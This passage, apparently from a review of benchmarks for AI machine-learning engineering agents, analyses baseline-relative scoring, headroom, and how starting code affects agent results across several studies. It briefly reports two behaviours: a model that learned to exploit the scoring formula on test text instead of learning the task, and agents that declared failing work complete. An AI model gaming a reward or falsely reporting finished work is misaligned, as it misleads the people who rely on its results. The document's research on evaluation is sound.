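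A pass threshold based on the gap between the baseline and the reference solution is attainable as long as the reference solution is real, whereas a fixed percentage gain over the baseline can be impossible. *MLRC-Bench* counts a run as a success if it closes at least 5% of the gap, which requires a gain of about 3% over the baseline on the forgetting task and 31% on the hidden-phrase task.

Liu and colleagues use a similar rule as a training reward. When an edit to the program runs successfully, the reward is the change in the result divided by the gap between the starting script and the best human score. An invalid action or an error earns −1. If a run has no errors, its rewards add up to the share of the gap it closed. They report results as percentage gains, so the scoring rule used in testing differs from the one used in training.

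### The logarithmic scale

Lupidi and colleagues supply no baseline, so the worst valid run by any agent scores zero. They use a logarithmic scale so that equal proportional cuts in error increase the score by equal amounts. Raising accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 counts as much as raising it from 0.90 to 0.99, because both remove nine-tenths of the errors.

On their task about mathematical word problems, the best published accuracy is 0.942, which leaves an error of 0.058. Suppose that the worst run gets every answer wrong. An accuracy of 0.50 then earns

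$$\frac{\log(1/0.5)}{\log(1/0.058)} \approx 0.24,$$

and an accuracy of 0.90 earns 0.81. On a linear scale between the same two points, the scores would be 0.53 and 0.96. The logarithmic rule gives less credit for reaching a mediocre result and more for the last few percentage points.

The score's zero point depends on which agents took part. If the worst run had an accuracy of 0.30 instead of 0, the agent with 0.50 accuracy would score 0.14 instead of 0.24. Adding a very weak agent can therefore raise the scores of all the others. The worst valid run gets the same zero as a crash, and a perfect result would have an infinite score.

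### How a new baseline can reverse a ranking

Suppose two agents work on two classification tasks, A and B. Agent 1 reaches an accuracy of 0.51 on A and 0.94 on B. Agent 2 reaches 0.40 on A and 0.99 on B. The baselines are 0.34 on A and 0.94 on B.

Agent 1 gains $0.17/0.34 = 50\%$ on A and nothing on B, for an average of 25%. Agent 2 gains $0.06/0.34 = 17.6\%$ on A and $0.05/0.94 = 5.3\%$ on B, for an average of 11.5%, less than half of Agent 1's.

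Now suppose the benchmark's designers supply a better script for task A, with an accuracy of 0.50, and count any result below the baseline as zero gain. Agent 1's gain on A shrinks to 2%, and its average falls to 1.0%. Agent 2's result on A falls below the new baseline, so its gain there is zero, but its gain on B is unchanged and its average is 2.7%. Agent 2 now leads, although neither agent's final accuracy has changed on either task.

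Changing the scoring rule can also reverse the ranking, even if the baselines stay the same. One such rule is error reduction, $(s-b)/(1-b)$, the share of the baseline's errors that the agent removes. It equals the position between baseline and reference when the reference is a perfect program. With the original baselines, agent 1 removes 26% of the errors on A and none on B, while agent 2 removes 9% on A and 83% on B.

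| Scoring rule | Baseline on A | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average percentage gain | 0.34 | 25% | 11.5% |
| Average error reduction | 0.34 | 13% | 46% |
| Tasks with any gain | 0.34 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Tasks with a gain above 10% | 0.34 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Average percentage gain, losses count as zero | 0.50 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Average percentage gain, losses count in full | 0.50 | 1.0% | −7.3% |

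The last two rows show that the reversal depends on the floor. If losses count in full, agent 1 stays ahead with the new baseline.

The rules give different results because they weight the tasks differently. Without a floor, percentage gain weights each extra point of accuracy by $1/b$, which is 2.9 on task A and 1.1 on task B. Error reduction weights it by $1/(1-b)$, which is 1.5 on A and 16.7 on B. Percentage gain therefore favours agents that do well where the baseline is weak, and error reduction favours those that do well where it is strong.

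Error reduction is usually more informative when accuracy is already high, since a program with an accuracy of 0.99 makes a sixth as many mistakes as one with 0.94. But it also magnifies chance differences in accuracy. On task B, a difference of half a percentage point changes the error reduction by 8 percentage points.

This example keeps the final results fixed to isolate the effect of the scoring rule. Real agents would also behave differently if they started from a different baseline. Agent 1 might have built on the better script and finished well above 0.51, and agent 2 might have restored that script instead of submitting a program with an accuracy of 0.40.

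### How much room the baseline leaves

Headroom is the difference between the baseline's result and the best attainable result. A maximum percentage gain that assumes perfect accuracy can overstate headroom, because ambiguous or mislabelled examples may make perfect accuracy impossible. Designers therefore rarely know a task's headroom until strong agents have tried it.

In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) had GPT-5 create whole tasks, including the baseline code. GPT-5 proposed 1,000 topics, and 914 passed a check for a suitable dataset. Automated testing and repair then produced 555 working tasks. The final check required only that a trial run finish without an error and return a finite score, so the baseline did not have to reach a minimum score.

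GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times.

| Result of GPT-5's attempts | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently beat the baseline | 175 | 31.5% |
| Beat it in some attempts | 185 | 33.3% |
| Produced valid solutions but never beat it | 123 | 22.2% |
| Never produced a valid solution | 72 | 13.0% |

The 123 tasks in the third row could have strong baselines that leave little room for improvement, or they could have plenty of room that GPT-5 failed to use. We can't tell which from a pass-or-fail result. Comparing these baselines with a well-tuned standard method on the same data would help.

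Baseline strength also affected the training data in this study. Cai and colleagues used GPT-5's runs as examples for training smaller models, and one of their filters kept only runs that beat the baseline. Such a filter would keep almost every working run, including mediocre ones, if the baseline were very weak, and none if it were very strong. Another filter, which didn't involve the baseline, compared each run with other runs on the same task using $z = (s-\mu)/\sigma$, where $s$ is the run's score, $\mu$ is the other runs' average score and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation.

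Training on the filtered runs raised the largest student model's score on *MLAgentBench* from 0.126 to 0.420, although scores varied considerably across the three repetitions of the test.

Published methods can also be weaker baselines than they appear. Ellington, Wang and colleagues tested whether a language model could match new deep-learning methods with ordinary ones in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (October 2026). They took 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. In each attempt, Claude Opus 5 wrote one script, which could run for up to 30 minutes with no GPU or pretrained weights. More than half of the scripts that earned a score used gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that combines many small decision trees.

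The researchers measured each script's strength as

$$\frac{M_{auto} - M_{trivial}}{M_{DL} - M_{trivial}},$$

where $M_{auto}$ is the script's result, $M_{DL}$ is the published deep-learning result and $M_{trivial}$ is the result of a trivial rule, such as always predicting the most common class. A score of 0 means no better than the trivial rule, and 1 means as good as the published method.

The median over the 36 tasks was 0.955, and the mean was 0.857. On 12 tasks, the typical script matched or beat the published method. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced nothing that could be scored. Counting these as zero lowers the mean to 0.796 but leaves the median unchanged.

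If an improvement benchmark used one of those 12 methods as its baseline, an agent could succeed by ignoring the supplied code and writing a standard script. Success would then be weak evidence that the agent understood or improved the method. Benchmark designers could use the same procedure to screen their tasks and replace any baseline that a 30-minute script beats.

The study has some limits as evidence about agent benchmarks:

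- The tasks come from the physical and life sciences and required public data. They may not be typical of the machine-learning papers that benchmarks such as *DeltaML-Bench* use.
- The prompt asked for a reasonable baseline, not necessarily a simple one, and 47 of the 157 scored scripts used a deep-learning library.
- The task documentation usually stated the published score, so the model often knew what it had to match.
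- On six tasks, the median strength was below 0.5, so a standard script is not always a strong baseline.

### Published numbers and fresh runs

Ellington and colleagues also compare new runs with published numbers. They tried to rebuild each paper's data split and metric, but could not match them exactly for some tasks because the data or code had changed. Any benchmark that takes its baseline from a paper has this problem.

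Let $b_{pub}$ be the published result and $b_{rerun}$ the result of running the same code in the agent's environment. The agent's apparent improvement has two parts:

$$s - b_{pub} = (s - b_{rerun}) + (b_{rerun} - b_{pub}).$$

The first bracket is the improvement due to the agent. The second is the difference between the two environments, and it can hide a real improvement or create a false one. Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 0.80, but its code reaches only 0.78 in the agent's environment. An agent that raises this to 0.795 has improved the program but appears to have made it worse. If the code reaches 0.82 instead, an agent that changes nothing appears to have gained 2.5%.

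In *DeltaML-Bench*, the baseline is the published number, while the agent's result comes from an evaluation function in its own submission. The two can therefore differ in how they split or scale the data, even if the agent is honest. Two electricity-transformer tasks start from different published methods, and GPT-5 with ARG had average gains of 40.5% and 1.8% on them in its 12-hour runs. One baseline may have been much weaker, but a 40% gain on a well-studied dataset is also large enough to justify checking that the agent's result and the published number measure the same thing.

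None of the published references that Kampa and colleagues list comes from a directly comparable setup. On the forest task, GPT-5.5 averaged an accuracy of 0.972, above the published reference of 0.969. But it had about 465,000 training rows, while the published model had about 310,000, so the extra data may explain its lead. The units can also differ. The reference for the language-modelling task was originally 1.4697 nats per character, which equals 2.120 bits per character, the unit the benchmark uses. Without the conversion, an agent that matched the reference would seem to have a 44% higher error.

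Their baselines avoid most of these problems because they come from running the supplied scripts on the benchmark's own data. However, each script ran only once, and on five of the seven tasks it made five passes through the training data. The agents had 40 to 120 minutes per task, so some of their gains may come from training for longer. Running the original model for the full time limit would show how much of the gain comes from the extra training.

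The safest baseline is the average of several runs of the unchanged code, run with the same data, hardware, time limit and evaluation code as the agent's submission. A reference solution should be measured the same way. When *MLRC-Bench* has to create a new test set, it reruns the top human solution on that set if the code is available.

If the baseline comes from a single lucky run, every agent's gain on that task looks too small. The order of the agents on that task stays the same, but some may miss a pass threshold they would otherwise have reached.

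## What happens when the starting code is changed

Starting code can shift the score and also change the program an agent writes, because an agent given a complete script may work differently from one given no code. To measure this effect, researchers have to run the same agent on the same task with different starting code and grade every result on one fixed scale.

### What a clean test requires

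On the forest task, a clean test would give some runs the working `train.py` and others the version with three empty functions. Everything else would have to match:

- the language model and its scaffold;
- the task description, the data and any advice in the prompt;
- the time limit, the hardware and the number of attempts;
- the grader and its scale.

The last condition rules out baseline-relative scores because the runs with empty functions have no baseline. The results for both groups would be plain accuracy and the share of runs that produced a valid result.

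Such a test also needs many runs. Suppose the outcome is a medal and about half of all runs win one. With $n$ runs in each group, the difference between the two medal rates has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5/n}$, so a difference of 10 percentage points equals two standard errors when $n$ is 200. Using the same tasks in both groups somewhat reduces the number of runs needed, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

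Five studies vary the starting code. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives software agents either an ordinary code repository or the same repository after another agent's failed attempt at the task. *BuggyMLE* inserts different numbers of faults into working machine-learning repositories. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents either improve a solver or write one themselves. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long software projects, compares agents that continue their own code with agents that continue correct reference code. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) trains a small model on a mix of from-scratch and improvement prompts.

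The table orders them by how well they isolate the starting code, with the best first.

| Study | Tasks | Starting code compared | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Software | With and without a failed attempt | Nothing by design |
| *BuggyMLE* | Machine learning | Few faults or many | The target of the main score; repository size in the hardest group |
| Lv and colleagues | Optimization | A complete solver or none | Stopping points on one problem, computer settings on another |
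| Shen and colleagues | Software | The agent's own code or correct code | Number of attempts, conversation history |
| Yang and colleagues | Machine learning | The agent's own earlier solution or none | Training, and the number of solutions per test |

None of these main comparisons varies only whether the agent starts from a working machine-learning baseline or an empty folder. The best-controlled study uses software tasks, and its inherited code never passes the grader.

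### Five optimization problems, with and without a solver

Lv and colleagues make the most direct comparison between improving a baseline and building from scratch, though their tasks involve optimization rather than model training. The agent produces a solver, a program that searches for a good answer to a planning problem, and a checker scores that answer. The work still resembles machine-learning engineering because each experiment takes time and the final test uses problem instances the agent has not seen.

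In both versions of a task, the agent gets the problem description, the file formats, practice instances and a checker. The improving version adds a complete solver written by human experts. There are five problems:

- **Flow-shop scheduling:** order a set of jobs so that a line of machines finishes them as early as possible.
- **Travelling salesman:** find the shortest round trip through thousands of cities.
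- **Glass cutting:** cut an ordered set of panes from sheets with defects and waste as little glass as possible.
- **Grid maintenance:** schedule work on an electricity network at low risk.
- **Truck loading:** pack car parts into trucks at low transport and storage cost.

The last three come from industrial competitions. Three agents worked on every problem in both versions: Kimi-code with Kimi K3, Zcode with GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Harness with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A fourth, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, only improved the solvers for the first two problems.

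The table gives results on unseen instances, and lower is better throughout. Each of the last two columns lists results for Kimi-code, Zcode and DeepSeek Harness, in that order. A gap is the percentage by which a solver's result exceeds a reference value, usually the best known, so a negative gap means the solver beat the reference on average.

| Problem and measure | Supplied solver | Agents' improved versions | Agents' solvers from scratch |
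|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-shop scheduling, gap | 2.05% | 0.69%, 0.45%, 1.08% | −0.22%, −0.45%, −0.46% |
| Travelling salesman, gap | 2.24% | 0.014%, 0.051%, 0.020% | 0.73%, 2.20%, 0.40% |
| Glass cutting, waste | 5.34% | 5.19%, 5.32%, 5.30% | 27.4%, 18.7%, 23.4% |
| Grid maintenance, risk score on 6 of 15 instances | 17,166 | 16,981, 16,959, 16,987 | 16,696, 17,888, 16,740 |
| Truck loading, gap on 83 of 105 instances | 0.42% | −0.29%, 0.27%, 0.21% | 21.7%, 63.4%, 34.1% |

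Every improved version beat the supplied solver on average, although Zcode's glass-cutting program exceeded its memory limit in 15 of 45 runs. Results varied much more when the agents started from scratch. On glass cutting, even the best program written from scratch wasted 3.5 times as much glass as the supplied solver. On flow-shop scheduling, all three agents did better from scratch than when improving the supplied solver. Their from-scratch programs beat the reference value in 72% to 85% of runs, while the supplied solver never beat it.

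The travelling salesman result depends on which version of the expert solver the agents are compared with. The supplied program keeps a population of 300 candidate tours and combines pairs of them to make better ones. All four agents cut its gap from 2.24% to less than 0.08%. When the researchers changed only the population size, from 300 to 100, the gap fell to 0.0143%, slightly better than the best agent's 0.0144%. The agents had beaten that setting on the smaller practice instances, but the advantage disappeared on the larger ones. Codex, which had the best practice result of the four agents, finished last on the final test.

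All the from-scratch solvers also have a smaller gap than the unmodified program, though Zcode's is only slightly smaller. With the better setting, the program's gap is much smaller than any of theirs. A benchmark that used the default setting as its baseline would have counted all seven agent-written solvers as successes.

The solvers written from scratch were more reliable, however. On grid maintenance, each produced a valid schedule in at least 44 of 45 runs, compared with 24 for the supplied solver and 27 to 38 for the improved versions. On truck loading, all of their runs were valid, compared with 271 of 315 for the supplied solver and 271 to 299 for the improved versions. The agents that started with expert code therefore kept some of its failures as well as its strengths.

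Lv and colleagues attribute the mixed results from scratch to problem complexity, arguing that agents can write a strong solver when the algorithm is fairly simple but fall behind when good results require an intricate one. That is plausible, but the strength of the supplied solvers could explain part of the pattern. The supplied flow-shop solver was well short of the best known results, and the grid-maintenance solver often failed outright. These are the only two problems on which any from-scratch solver beat the agent's own improved version. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because each problem came with one supplied solver.

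In the flow-shop comparison, the runs that improved the supplied solver had different stopping points from the other experiments, so the two versions of the task may not have had equal budgets. The from-scratch solvers also sometimes exceeded their time limits, but by at most six seconds, and the shortest limit was six minutes. A more serious problem is that each agent developed each solver only once. The repeated runs show how much a finished solver's results vary, but not how different a second solver by the same agent would have been.

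### Inherited work that is wrong, and inherited work that is right

In *SWE-Residual*, the difference between the two conditions is much smaller. The agent always starts in an existing repository or computer environment. In the clean condition, nobody has worked on the request yet. In the other, an earlier agent has tried and declared the work complete, but the hidden tests still fail. The new agent gets the original request and no information about the earlier attempt.

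To build these cases, Li and colleagues ran three open-weight models on two existing benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench. They kept failed attempts that the model had submitted as complete, and two people checked that each one was a coherent attempt at the request. This produced 198 starting states from 111 tasks. The median DeepSWE state passes 98.4% of the hidden tests, but a run counts as a success only if the final program passes all of them.

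All five agents they tested did much worse with the extra code.

| Agent | DeepSWE, clean start | DeepSWE, inherited attempt | Gap in points | Terminal-Bench, clean start | Terminal-Bench, inherited attempt | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 52.2 | 47.6% | 14.3% | 33.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 20.6 | 33.3% | 12.7% | 20.6 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 53.5 | 38.1% | 14.3% | 23.8 |
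| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 32.0 | 71.4% | 36.5% | 34.9 |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 44.8 | 42.9% | 20.6% | 22.2 |

The starting state also changes the ranking. On DeepSWE, GLM-5.3 Flash is 17.8 points ahead of Qwen 3.8 Flash from a clean start but 15.2 points behind it after inheriting an attempt. The Terminal-Bench figures are less precise because they cover only 21 tasks, so each task counts for almost five points.

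In 59% to 88% of the failed DeepSWE runs, depending on the agent, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. The agents could usually pass those tests from a clean start, passing 73% to 88% of them, but with the inherited attempt they passed only 14% to 48%. Li and colleagues call this pattern acceptance bias, meaning that the agent relies on the existing work to decide what remains to be done, without checking that work against the request.

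Two further measurements support this reading. In failed runs, agents kept 86% to 99% of the earlier agent's lines. When a correct solution required changing a file that the earlier agent had overlooked, agents did so in 40% to 48% of clean runs but only 7% to 15% of runs with an inherited attempt. They often opened these files without changing them. No agent deleted the earlier work and started again, though any of them could have.

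In one case, Gemini 3.8 Flash inherited an encryption package that failed 11 hidden tests, all of which the model could pass from a clean start. The model read the changes, ran the package's own tests, which passed, and submitted after 43 steps without editing any files.

GPT-6 Sol identified the fault and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 failed runs that the researchers sampled, while three of the other agents did so in at most 2 of 30. GPT-6 Sol still lost 32 points on DeepSWE, so noticing that inherited code is wrong recovers only part of the loss.

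These gaps would probably be smaller with a machine-learning baseline. The agents had no warning that the earlier work was incomplete, and its visible tests often passed. An agent improving a baseline has instructions to beat a known score, so it can't reasonably conclude that the work is finished. It could still accept the baseline's choice of model or data split without checking either.

Shen and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the inherited code is correct. Their benchmark has 26 software projects, each with 5 to 15 rounds of requests. In the main test, an agent builds on its own code from round to round, and the run stops at the first round where the program fails. In a second test, the researchers bring the project up to date with a reference solution and ask the agent to complete only the next round.

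Agents completed far more rounds when they started from correct code. From the third round to the eighth, agents working from the reference solution completed 52% to 57% of rounds. With their own code, the rate fell from 27% to 16% over the same rounds, even though the researchers counted the best of four attempts. Twelve of the 13 agents scored higher overall with the reference code. The exception, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 17.3 with its own code and 7.9 with the reference code.

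The study also reports that when agents started from the reference solution, they could complete 57% of the rounds they had previously failed. In the first round, both tests begin from the same state, yet on the second test agents completed 15% of the rounds they had failed on the first, which must reflect chance or differences in the procedure. The number of failed rounds also rises from 886 in round 1 to 2,931 in round 7, although each run stops at its first failure, so the later counts evidently include many rounds that the agent never reached. The 57% therefore reflects both bad starting code and rounds that the agent had no opportunity to try.

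Shen and colleagues also compare migration tasks, which begin with an old codebase, with construction tasks, which begin with an almost empty project. This comparison seems closer to the question of improving or building, but it is weaker evidence. They observe that agents generally score lower on migration, but the difference is small. The average across the 13 agents is about 23 for migration and 25 for construction, and six agents scored higher on migration. Tasks in which a later request overturns an earlier assumption also begin with little or no code, and their average is 21.8, lower than migration.

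There are only five migration projects, and they involve different work from building a new program. An agent migrating a program has to preserve its old behaviour while changing how it works, whereas an agent building a new one has no existing users to satisfy. The researchers chose not to treat the starting state as an independent variable. A proper comparison would have agents produce the same final program with and without the old code.

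### Evidence from machine-learning tasks

*BuggyMLE* varies the starting code on 22 of the easier Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench. MLE-bench supplies no code, so the researchers first built a working repository for each competition. An AI agent then inserted 1, 5, 10, or 23 to 60 faults, and other agents had to find and repair them without being given a list of them.

The inserted faults usually lower the score without stopping the program. In the first three groups, no single fault prevents the repository from producing a valid submission. Many of these repositories would therefore still count as working baselines under the classification test, though weaker than the originals. Since the competitions stay the same, comparing the groups shows how the quality of the starting code affects the result.

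| Faults inserted | Best full-repair rate of 14 models | Claude Opus 5.5, mean leaderboard percentile | Claude Haiku 5.5, mean leaderboard percentile | Repository before any faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 57.2 | 46.1 | 49.1 |
| 5 | 31.8% | 44.6 | 33.4 | 49.1 |
| 10 | 31.8% | 46.7 | 19.3 | 49.1 |
| 23 to 60 | 9.1% | 43.9 | 8.8 | 52.0 |

The fall from 95% to 9%, the study's headline result, exaggerates the effect of the starting code. A full repair requires the agent to recover at least 99% of the original performance and fix every fault the researchers had verified. Adding faults therefore raises the standard for a full repair as well as making the starting code worse. An agent with an 80% chance of fixing each fault, independently of the others, would fully repair 33% of repositories with five faults and 11% of those with ten, even though its skill would be the same in both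 groups.

The leaderboard percentile is a better measure for this purpose because its target is fixed. With one fault in the starting code, Claude Opus 5.5 ended well above the undamaged repository, so it must have improved the program beyond repairing it. With five faults, it ended below the undamaged repository and about 13 percentile points lower than with one fault. The competitions and turn limit were the same, so the drop came from the worse starting code. Additional faults made little further difference to Opus but hurt the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 far more, which suggests that weaker agents depend more on sound starting code.

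Repository size limits this comparison. The repositories in the last group are about twice as large as the others, so agents also had more code to read. The comparison covers only 22 tasks, so small differences mean little. Opus scored slightly higher with ten faults than with five, which is probably chance.

How often agents fix a fault also depends on the kind of fault. Some faults leave the validation score intact and damage only the test predictions. In one case, a label shifted by one position left the validation score at 0.953 while the test score was 0.017. All the models examined fixed such faults less often than visible ones. Agents also had more trouble with faults that looked like reasonable design choices, such as discarding too many of the common examples in an unbalanced dataset. A baseline with a flaw of this kind can mislead an agent for its whole run because nothing in the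 output reveals the flaw.

The same study trained a model with 9 billion parameters to repair such repositories. Its success rate on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of ordinary software faults, rose from 24% to 33%. But when writing machine-learning solutions from scratch, it scored slightly higher than it had before this training in some setups and lower in others. Skill at repairing existing code evidently does not transfer reliably to building a pipeline.

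Yang and colleagues asked whether an agent that builds solutions from scratch also benefits from training on improving them. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, separately on each of 12 Kaggle tasks from MLE-bench. Half the prompts asked the model to solve the task from scratch. The other half gave it a solution it had written in the previous step, along with the program's output, and asked for a better one.

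To test the mixture of prompts, the researchers also trained a version with only from-scratch prompts. The mixed version had the better final result on 10 of the 12 tasks and was 8% better on average. They conclude that training on both kinds of prompt can improve first solutions and the ability to revise them.

The ablation does not separate those two benefits. At test time, the agent in the mixed setup writes a solution from scratch and then revises it, and only the better of the two counts. A bad revision cannot lower the result, and the agent gets a second chance that the other version may not have had. The supplied code is also the model's own, so it contains no knowledge that the model lacked. To measure the effect of the training, the researchers could have given both versions the same number of attempts and compared their first solutions.

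Yang and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, struggled without starting code. On image tasks, it had trouble even loading the data. A program that crashed at that point received the same reward as one that failed on its last line, so the model had little to learn from. On a task about finding the phrase that conveys a tweet's sentiment, it learned to ignore the training data and search the test text directly with the scoring formula. The researchers responded by giving partial credit when a program loaded its data, built a model or reached another intermediate step. A working baseline would have completed those steps before training began, but training would then no longer have taught the model to do them.

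### A floor, saved work and a pull towards the supplied design

Starting code can affect a result in three ways. It provides a minimum score, because the agent can submit it unchanged. It saves effort, because the agent doesn't have to write and debug the parts that already work. It can also draw the agent towards the supplied design when a different one would be better.

The floor is the easiest to calculate. Let $X$ be the agent's result from scratch, $b$ the baseline's result and $Y$ the agent's result when it starts from the baseline, with higher values better. If the baseline did nothing except serve as a fallback, the agent would score the larger of $X$ and $b$. The total effect of the starting code is then

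$$E[Y] - E[X] = \big(E[\max(X,b)] - E[X]\big) + \big(E[Y] - E[\max(X,b)]\big).$$

The first bracket is the value of the floor. The second is the value of the saved work minus any loss from the pull.

A rough version of this calculation is possible using the Kimi-code averages from Lv and colleagues' experiments. Positive numbers in the table are improvements.

| Problem | Effect of the floor | Remaining effect |
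|---|---|---|
| Flow-shop scheduling, percentage points | 0 | −0.92 |
| Travelling salesman, percentage points | 0 | +0.71 |
| Glass cutting, percentage points | +22.0 | +0.16 |
| Grid maintenance, risk score | 0 | −284 |
| Truck loading, percentage points | +21.3 | +0.71 |

On glass cutting and truck loading, Kimi-code produces far better programs when it starts from the experts' solvers than when it builds from scratch, but nearly all of that advantage comes from the solvers themselves. Kimi-code's changes added less than one percentage point. An evaluation that reported only the final waste or cost would give the agent credit for the human experts' work.

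The floor also explains why OpenEvolve, a program-search method that the researchers ran for comparison, matched the experts exactly. It returned the glass-cutting solver unchanged after 50 evaluations. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the test procedure creates a floor by keeping the better of two solutions.

On the travelling salesman problem, the improvement is evidence of saved work rather than of the floor, because Kimi-code's own solver already beat the supplied default. The agent kept the experts' method for combining tours, which no agent matched from scratch, and found better settings for it. Two other results also support the saved-work effect. In Shen and colleagues' reference-code test, agents did much better when somebody else had completed the earlier rounds correctly. In *BuggyMLE*, Opus's percentile dropped when damaged code saved it less work.

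The two negative numbers are what we would expect if starting code pulls agents toward its own approach. Kimi-code could write a better flow-shop solver than the one it produced when it started from the experts' code, and it could have discarded that code and written the better solver. But unequal stopping points or an unlucky run could also explain the difference. The instructions also asked for an improved version of the existing program, which may have discouraged a fresh start.

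*SWE-Residual* has the strongest evidence that starting code pulls agents toward its own approach. None of the inherited code passes the grader, so it doesn't guarantee agents a minimum score, but most of it is correct, so it saves them a good deal of work. Yet agents did 21 to 54 points worse with it than without it. Some of that loss may come from the effort of understanding unfamiliar code, but the lines they kept and the files they neglected show that they also followed the earlier agent's plan. Agents that kept more of the inherited work tended to lose more, and three agents also tended to lose more in the runs where they kept more of it.

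In machine learning, the evidence that starting code pulls agents toward existing methods is mostly observational. *MLS-Bench* submissions recombined human methods, and *ResearchGym* runs on one task took nearly identical approaches. Neither observation is compared with runs in which the same agent had no code to copy. The agents might have chosen similar methods anyway, because they learned the same research literature in training.

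Measuring directly how much a baseline's design influences agents would require two baselines with the same score but different designs. On the forest task, these could be the neural network that reaches an accuracy of 0.806 and a set of decision trees tuned down to the same accuracy. Both would give agents the same score to fall back on and save them about the same amount of work. If agents that started with the network submitted networks more often than agents that started with trees, the difference would measure the design's influence. A third group with no baseline would show which design agents preferred on their own, and comparing final accuracies would show whether following the supplied design had reduced their accuracy.

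## When results from different studies can be compared

GPT-5 beat the baseline in 9.4% to 49.0% of its runs on DeltaML-Bench, depending on the scaffold and run length. On ResearchGym, an agent based on the same model did so in 1 of 15 runs, or 6.7%. In both benchmarks, the agent starts with working code and tries to improve on it, but the benchmarks differ in so many other ways that no single difference explains the gap.

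### One model, two benchmarks

| Condition | DeltaML-Bench | ResearchGym |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 48 | 5 |
| Runs | 192 six-hour runs or 96 twelve-hour runs per scaffold | 15 twelve-hour runs |
| Starting code | A paper's repository, including the paper's own method | A paper's repository, with the paper's own method removed |
| Result to beat | The number printed in the paper | The strongest older method in the folder |
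| Scaffold | Modular or ARG | RG-Agent, a single loop of tool use |
| Limit on model use | 100 million tokens | $10, which buys about 40 million input tokens |
| Hardware | One H100 GPU | One A100 GPU |

Some of these differences probably matter little. Moukpe and colleagues report that GPT-5 with ARG used an average of 16.1 million tokens in its 12-hour runs, far below the limit. The ResearchGym agent used about 15 million tokens on the main part of each task, so its smaller allowance usually did not hold it back, although it nearly ran out of money on one of the five tasks.

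The result to beat probably matters more. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose award-winning papers, but even most of those improved only slightly on older methods. On the first measure listed for each task, the removed method beat the strongest baseline by 1.1% to 4.5% on four tasks and by 21% on the fifth. An agent therefore had to use its own method to find a gain that had taken experts a whole paper, whereas on DeltaML-Bench a better learning rate is enough to succeed.

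Chance also affects the comparison, because the ResearchGym result comes from only 15 runs. The closest DeltaML-Bench result is for GPT-5 with the simpler Modular scaffold, which succeeded in 15.6% of 12-hour runs. If the true success rate on ResearchGym were also 15.6%, an agent would have a 30% chance of succeeding at most once in 15 independent runs. If the true rate were 49.0%, as in the ARG result, that chance would be below 0.1%. The ResearchGym result is therefore compatible with the Modular result and clearly different from the ARG result, but the comparison can't show whether that difference comes from the scaffold, the removed method or the choice of tasks.

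Three conclusions survive:

- GPT-5 succeeded more often with ARG than with Modular on the same DeltaML-Bench tasks.
- GPT-5 can beat a published baseline on both benchmarks, but it failed in more than half of its runs under every condition.
- On the ResearchGym tasks, with that scaffold and budget, success was rare.

The figures don't support the claim that removing a paper's method makes improvement several times harder. Researchers could test that claim by running one scaffold on the ResearchGym tasks with and without the removed method, and scoring both sets of runs against the same target.

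### Conditions that change along with the starting code

The same problem affects almost any pair of benchmarks. The hardware figures for MLE-bench, RE-Bench and MLRC-Bench in the next table come from a comparison by Garikaparthi and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Starting code | What the agent sees of the grading | Budget per run | Zero point | Upper marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | None | A format check | 24 hours, 24 GB of GPU memory | No medal | A medal on the human leaderboard |
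| AIRS-Bench | None | The evaluation script, without the test labels | 24 hours, one H200 GPU | The worst valid run by any agent | The best published result |
| 1GC-7RC | A working script | Locked evaluation code | 40 to 120 minutes, one GPU | The script's result | None |
| RE-Bench | A working solution | Its own score, on most tasks | 8 to 32 hours, 640 GB of GPU memory | The starting solution's result | A human reference solution |
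| MLRC-Bench | A working baseline | Read-only scripts, without the test files | 5 hours, at least 48 GB of GPU memory | The baseline's result | The top human entry |
| DeltaML-Bench | A repository with the published method | Its own score, on request | 6 or 12 hours, one H100 GPU | The published result | None |
| ResearchGym | A repository with older methods | A grader that it can run | 12 hours and $10, one A100 GPU | A raw score of zero | The removed method's result |

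No two rows differ only in starting code. Both from-scratch benchmarks allow 24 hours, while one of the benchmarks that has agents improve a baseline allows as little as 40 minutes. A difference between an AIRS-Bench result and a 1GC-7RC result could therefore come from the missing script, the longer run or the different zero point.

Where a scale puts zero can mislead even a careful reader. ResearchGym divides an agent's score by the score of the removed method. On its continual-learning task, the agent's best run scored 0.94, while the baseline already in the folder would score about 0.99, so the agent had made things worse. The 0.94 still looks close to the best known result, but on a scale that starts at the baseline, the same run would have a negative score.

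Benchmarks also differ in the outside help they allow.

| Benchmark | Pretrained weights | Internet access |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Allowed | Agents may not look up solutions |
| AIRS-Bench | Allowed, with a local store whose newest model is from 2021 | Allowed |
| ResearchGym | Available through Hugging Face | Web search with a cutoff of October 2024 and 160 blocked addresses |

1GC-7RC bans pretrained weights on six of its seven tasks. Moukpe and colleagues describe the agent's environment in DeltaML-Bench in some detail but mention no rule about pretrained weights or internet access, so a reader can't place the benchmark in this table. This matters because an agent that can download a strong pretrained model may beat a baseline without improving the method.

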